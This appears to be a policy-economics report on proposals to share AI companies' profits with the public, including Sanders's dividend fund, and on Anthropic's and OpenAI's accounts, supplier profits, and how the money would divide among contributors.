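AI companies may even want the government to own a stake in them. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. A government that owns part of them has more reason to rescue them. Sanders's bill forbids using the fund to bail out AI companies, but Congress could still bail them out with other money.

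People who receive a dividend might also become less willing to object to AI. A safety rule that cut AI share prices by 10% would cost each American about $100 a year, which might bother some people, but anyone who feared losing a job would surely care more about the job. Alaska offers weak evidence that dividends make people favor the industry that funds them. In 2020 its voters rejected higher taxes on oil companies by about 58% to 42%, but many of them work in the industry or depend on its spending, and the companies advertised heavily. Alaskans clearly do defend the dividend itself. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising a much larger one, and then tried to cut the state university's funding by about 40%.

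### Shares that people can sell

If people held the shares directly, no commission would control them. Russia did something similar from 1992, giving nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. With prices rising fast and wages often unpaid, many people sold their vouchers for very little. Others put theirs into investment funds that collapsed. Managers and a few well-connected buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

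Americans in 2026 are far richer than Russians were then, and their stock market works. But an equal split of 5% of OpenAI would give each person shares worth $125, and many people would probably sell within weeks. That would work as a one-off payment, but it wouldn't give them a lasting share of AI rents. Alaska's dividend has lasted partly because residents can't sell their claim to the fund.

### Whether investors would stay away

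David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, calls Sanders's plan "straight up confiscation of property". The bill describes the levy as an excise tax, possibly because the Constitution requires direct taxes, such as taxes on property, to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. A court would have to decide whether the levy qualifies as an excise tax.

Economists have long known that a surprise one-time tax on existing wealth does little harm to investment, because the money is already spent. But it is hard to convince investors that it won't happen again, and for new companies Sanders's tax would be permanent. Suppose an investor can put $10 million into a start-up with a one in ten chance of being worth $150 million to her, and otherwise nothing. Her average payoff is $15 million, so she invests. If the government takes half of any success, her average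 payoff falls to $7.5 million, less than she would put in, so she doesn't.

Sanders's supporters can reply that the industry earns large rents, meaning returns beyond what investors need in order to invest. An investor who needed no more than $150 million from a success worth $300 million would still invest after losing half. The damage to investment therefore depends on how much of AI income is rent. It would probably be worst for start-ups just under $200 million in sales, which would have a strong reason to stay below that threshold. A tax that took a small share at first and more as a company grew would do less harm.

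### Contributors in other countries

Sanders argues that AI was built on the output of all humanity, but his dividend would go only to people in America. Dividing $350 billion among everyone in the world would give each person about $43 a year. That is about 43 hours' pay for a data labeller in Nairobi who earns a dollar an hour, but it would be far less popular with American voters than $1,000.

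Public ownership proposals can also leave out wealthy countries. *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026), a post by the Institute for the Future of Work in London, argues that Britain can't copy Sanders's proposal because the AI companies aren't British. When British employees use AI tools at work, they may be training American models on how their jobs are done. Standard contracts often don't prevent this, and the institute found that most British firms didn't know it was happening. It wants firms to negotiate better contracts and unions to have a say, which would protect know-how that AI companies haven't yet collected.

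Since 2020, Britain has charged large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces 2% of the revenue they earn from British users, wherever the company is based. It could extend this tax to AI services and pay the proceeds to its residents. However, American governments have threatened tariffs over such taxes, and a poor country with few paying AI users would collect very little from one, however much training data its people had contributed.

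## Company accounts: how large AI rents are and how far they would spread

A licence, a levy or a dividend can only share out money that somebody earns. AI developers are increasing their sales extremely fast but have so far made little or no profit. Anthropic spends more than half of its revenue on computing power.

### What the developers earn

Anthropic had to disclose its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added results for July to September a week later. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, OpenAI's audited figures for 2025 became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified them. The Anthropic figures below come from Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and Sacra's investment research profile, *Anthropic*.

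| | Anthropic, July–September 2026 | Anthropic, January–September 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0bn | $33.2bn | $13.1bn |
| Operating costs | $17.5bn | $34.5bn | $34.0bn |
| Operating loss | $0.6bn | $1.3bn | $20.9bn |
| Net loss | $23.3bn | $104.0bn | $60.4bn |

Most of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss is an accounting effect. The company had borrowed through *convertible notes*, loans that lenders can swap for shares. The notes became more valuable because the company's stock rose (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash left the company. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) puts the charge at $94 billion.

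The operating loss is a better guide to the business. In the third quarter it included a non-cash charge of $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue, which is $5.7 billion a year at that rate. Anthropic also reports an "adjusted" profit of about $2.5 billion for the quarter, or 15% of revenue, but this excludes the shares it gives its staff. Those shares are a real cost because they reduce the other owners' stakes in the company.

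The headline accounts don't show spending on data separately, but some of the sellers' figures are known. The expert platform Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported in a Chinese article, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026). Mercor paid roughly two thirds of that revenue to contractors. About 91% of the revenue, or $560 million, came from model developers, while Anthropic alone spent $8.9 billion on computing in the same six months. The six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Tunguz cites $10 billion a year for the whole data industry, which is still only about a quarter of Anthropic's computing bill at its latest rate.

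### What their suppliers earn

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. That was about ten times its revenue of $41 million, a figure from IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing. In 2025 OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion in costs, more than its entire revenue.

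The suppliers have made much larger profits than the developers. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, made a net profit of about $120 billion on sales of $216 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2026. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of about $46 billion on sales of $129 billion in 2025, although much of that came from ordinary web hosting and storage. Nvidia's profit was about 20 times what Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate.

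Anthropic's purchases suggest that computing power is scarce. The company bought $5 billion of computing power at short notice in the third quarter and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Long contracts are cheaper but riskier for the buyer. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion falls due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% by value of seven contracts worth $630 billion. If customers spend less than Anthropic expects, its suppliers will still collect most of their money, and its shareholders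 and anyone else with a share of its profits will bear the loss.

### How much of the profit is rent

Part of any profit isn't rent, because investors would have put their money elsewhere if they expected nothing back.

Anthropic has raised about $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz. If investors need 10% a year on all of it, they need about $14 billion, and a profit of $5.7 billion a year contains no rent. But Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the money, and the same profit would be a return of about 57% on the roughly $10 billion it had used up. The rent is probably somewhere between these two estimates. Investors also backed developers that did badly, and the successful ones have to make up for those losses before investors as a group earn any rent.

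Competition may also pass the gains on to users. Anthropic says lower prices and discounts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Matt Rogers, a technology executive, who calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Sacra reports that the coding company Cursor has already built a model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

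If a law firm would pay $50 to have a contract checked and the price falls from $20 to $10, the firm's gain rises from $30 to $40. A claim on the developer's profits gives no share of that $40.

There is also evidence on the other side. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the quarter despite the lower prices, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Few newcomers could match its spending on computing, so the surviving companies might eventually be able to charge more.

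The case for rent is stronger for chips. Nvidia keeps about 55 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, surely more than it needs to keep selling the chips it has already designed. Some of that profit repays years of research, and competitors are trying to take the rest. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Anthropic has a small team designing chips.

### What a share price measures

Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Krudy 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). That is more than 260 times its annualised third-quarter profit. Anthropic would have to earn $60 billion a year to bring the ratio down to 25, which would be more usual for a large company. Buyers are paying for profits they expect later, and some investors doubt that those profits will come. Will Hobbs, who runs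 investments at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the price was "too rich for our tastes".

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above their offer price on the first day of trading, briefly valuing the company at over $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). A 5% stake would have risen from $75 billion to about $100 billion without Anthropic earning any more money. A public fund that sold at that price would have cash, and the buyer would take on the risk that the rents never arrive. A fund that kept its shares, as Sanders's would with its $7 trillion, would still bear that risk.

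### Which rents a claim on data can reach

Suppose customers pay $100 for an AI service. The developer spends $60 on chips and $25 on staff and everything else, and keeps $15. The chips cost $25 to make, so the chip maker keeps $35. For simplicity, this example treats all of the $15 and the $35 as rent.

Contributors who own a tenth of the developer's profits get $1.50. A tenth of all the rent would be $5, but the developer works out its profit after paying the chip maker and any power company that charges more because data centres need its electricity.

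Contributors could get more if they controlled data that no developer could do without. The developer would then pay them up to $15 rather than shut down. To pay more, it would need cheaper chips. The chip maker might cut its price, because losing the sale would cost it $35, but only if nobody else wanted the chips. While other buyers are queuing, it can sell the chips to one of them, perhaps one that doesn't need the data. Most contributors are in a much weaker position, since developers can replace their data.

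Some companies collect rent at several stages. Google sells computing to Anthropic, owns part of the company, and competes with it. If contributors had a share of the profits from Google's own models, their payments would depend on how much Google charged its AI team for chips, just as a writer's share of a film's net profit depends on the costs the studio charges to the film.

### Dividing the money

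The table divides a hypothetical pool of $10 billion a year equally among 500,000 works, 340 million US residents or 8.3 billion people, and does the same with three pools based on company accounts. The figures for Anthropic assume a full year at the third-quarter rate.

| Yearly pool | Per work | Per US resident | Per person on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | $20,000 | $29 | $1.20 |
| 10% of Anthropic's adjusted profit ($1bn) | $2,000 | $3 | $0.12 |
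| 10% of Anthropic's revenue ($6.8bn) | $13,600 | $20 | $0.82 |
| 10% of Nvidia's profit ($12bn) | $24,000 | $35 | $1.45 |

If Anthropic paid out a tenth of its revenue, the payment would exceed its profit for the year, counting shares given to staff as a cost. The company would have to raise its prices, cut its spending or run at a loss.

The next table shows four ways to spend the $1 billion pool. For wages, we assume that 30,000 experts earn $50 an hour through an agency that keeps a third. The licence covers 500,000 books and splits the money equally between author and publisher. Data equity divides the money evenly across a collection of 15 trillion tokens, the size of the one used for Llama 3.

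| Way of paying | Recipients | Typical payment | Where the money concentrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 30,000 experts | $22,000 for about 440 hours' work | The agency gets $333m |
| Bargained licence | Authors and publishers of 500,000 books | $1,000 each per book | A publisher with 14,000 books gets $14m |
| Data equity | Everyone whose text is in the collection | $7 for a novel, 67 cents for 7,500 words of posts | Owners of the largest archives get most |
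| Public fund | All US residents | $3 | Equal inside the country, nothing outside it |

When the pool is fixed, arrangements that reach more people pay each person less. Most of the data equity payments would be too small to be worth sending.

The wage figure overstates how much the experts gain, because they have to work for it. An expert who could earn $40 an hour elsewhere is $10 an hour better off, or about $4,400 over the year. The other three groups don't have to do anything new for their money.

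Several assumptions drive these results:

- **The size of the pool.** Authors might never win $1 billion a year. The disclosed licensing deals from 2016 to 2025 add up to only $677 million, and a union gains little until it covers nearly everyone whose work could replace its members'.
- **Who counts as a contributor.** If data equity covered only books, a novelist's payment would rise from $7 to about $2,000 before any split with the publisher.
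- **Which companies pay.** A government can tax chip makers as well as developers. Adding a tenth of Nvidia's profit would raise the public fund's payment from $3 to about $38, while contributors with shares in a model would get nothing extra.
- **Whether there is a profit.** Anthropic's adjusted figures imply a loss of around $0.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI lost money throughout 2025. A share of profits would have paid nothing in those periods, but workers and publishers with fixed fees would still have collected.

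### If AI income grows much larger

Three dollars a year would make little difference to anyone, but AI could eventually produce far more income than these accounts show. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the US economy up to 2030 under three scenarios, without attaching probabilities to them. In the modest scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would have been without AI. In the extreme scenario, it is 32% higher, and workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%.

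Without AI, workers would get $60 of every $100 of output and owners of capital would get $40. In the extreme scenario, that $100 of output would become $132, of which workers would get about $59 and owners about $73. Workers as a group would gain nothing, and the owners' extra $33 would come to roughly $10 trillion a year in an economy the size of today's. A tenth of that would pay each US resident about $3,000 a year.

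Much of the $10 trillion wouldn't be rent, because investors would need some of it as a return on the new data centres and machines. The rent also might not last. Korinek and colleagues explain that in standard models firms eventually build enough machines to push the return on capital back to its usual level, and the gains then go to wages. This takes time, and in the extreme scenario nearly one in five office and professional workers would be unemployed in the meantime.
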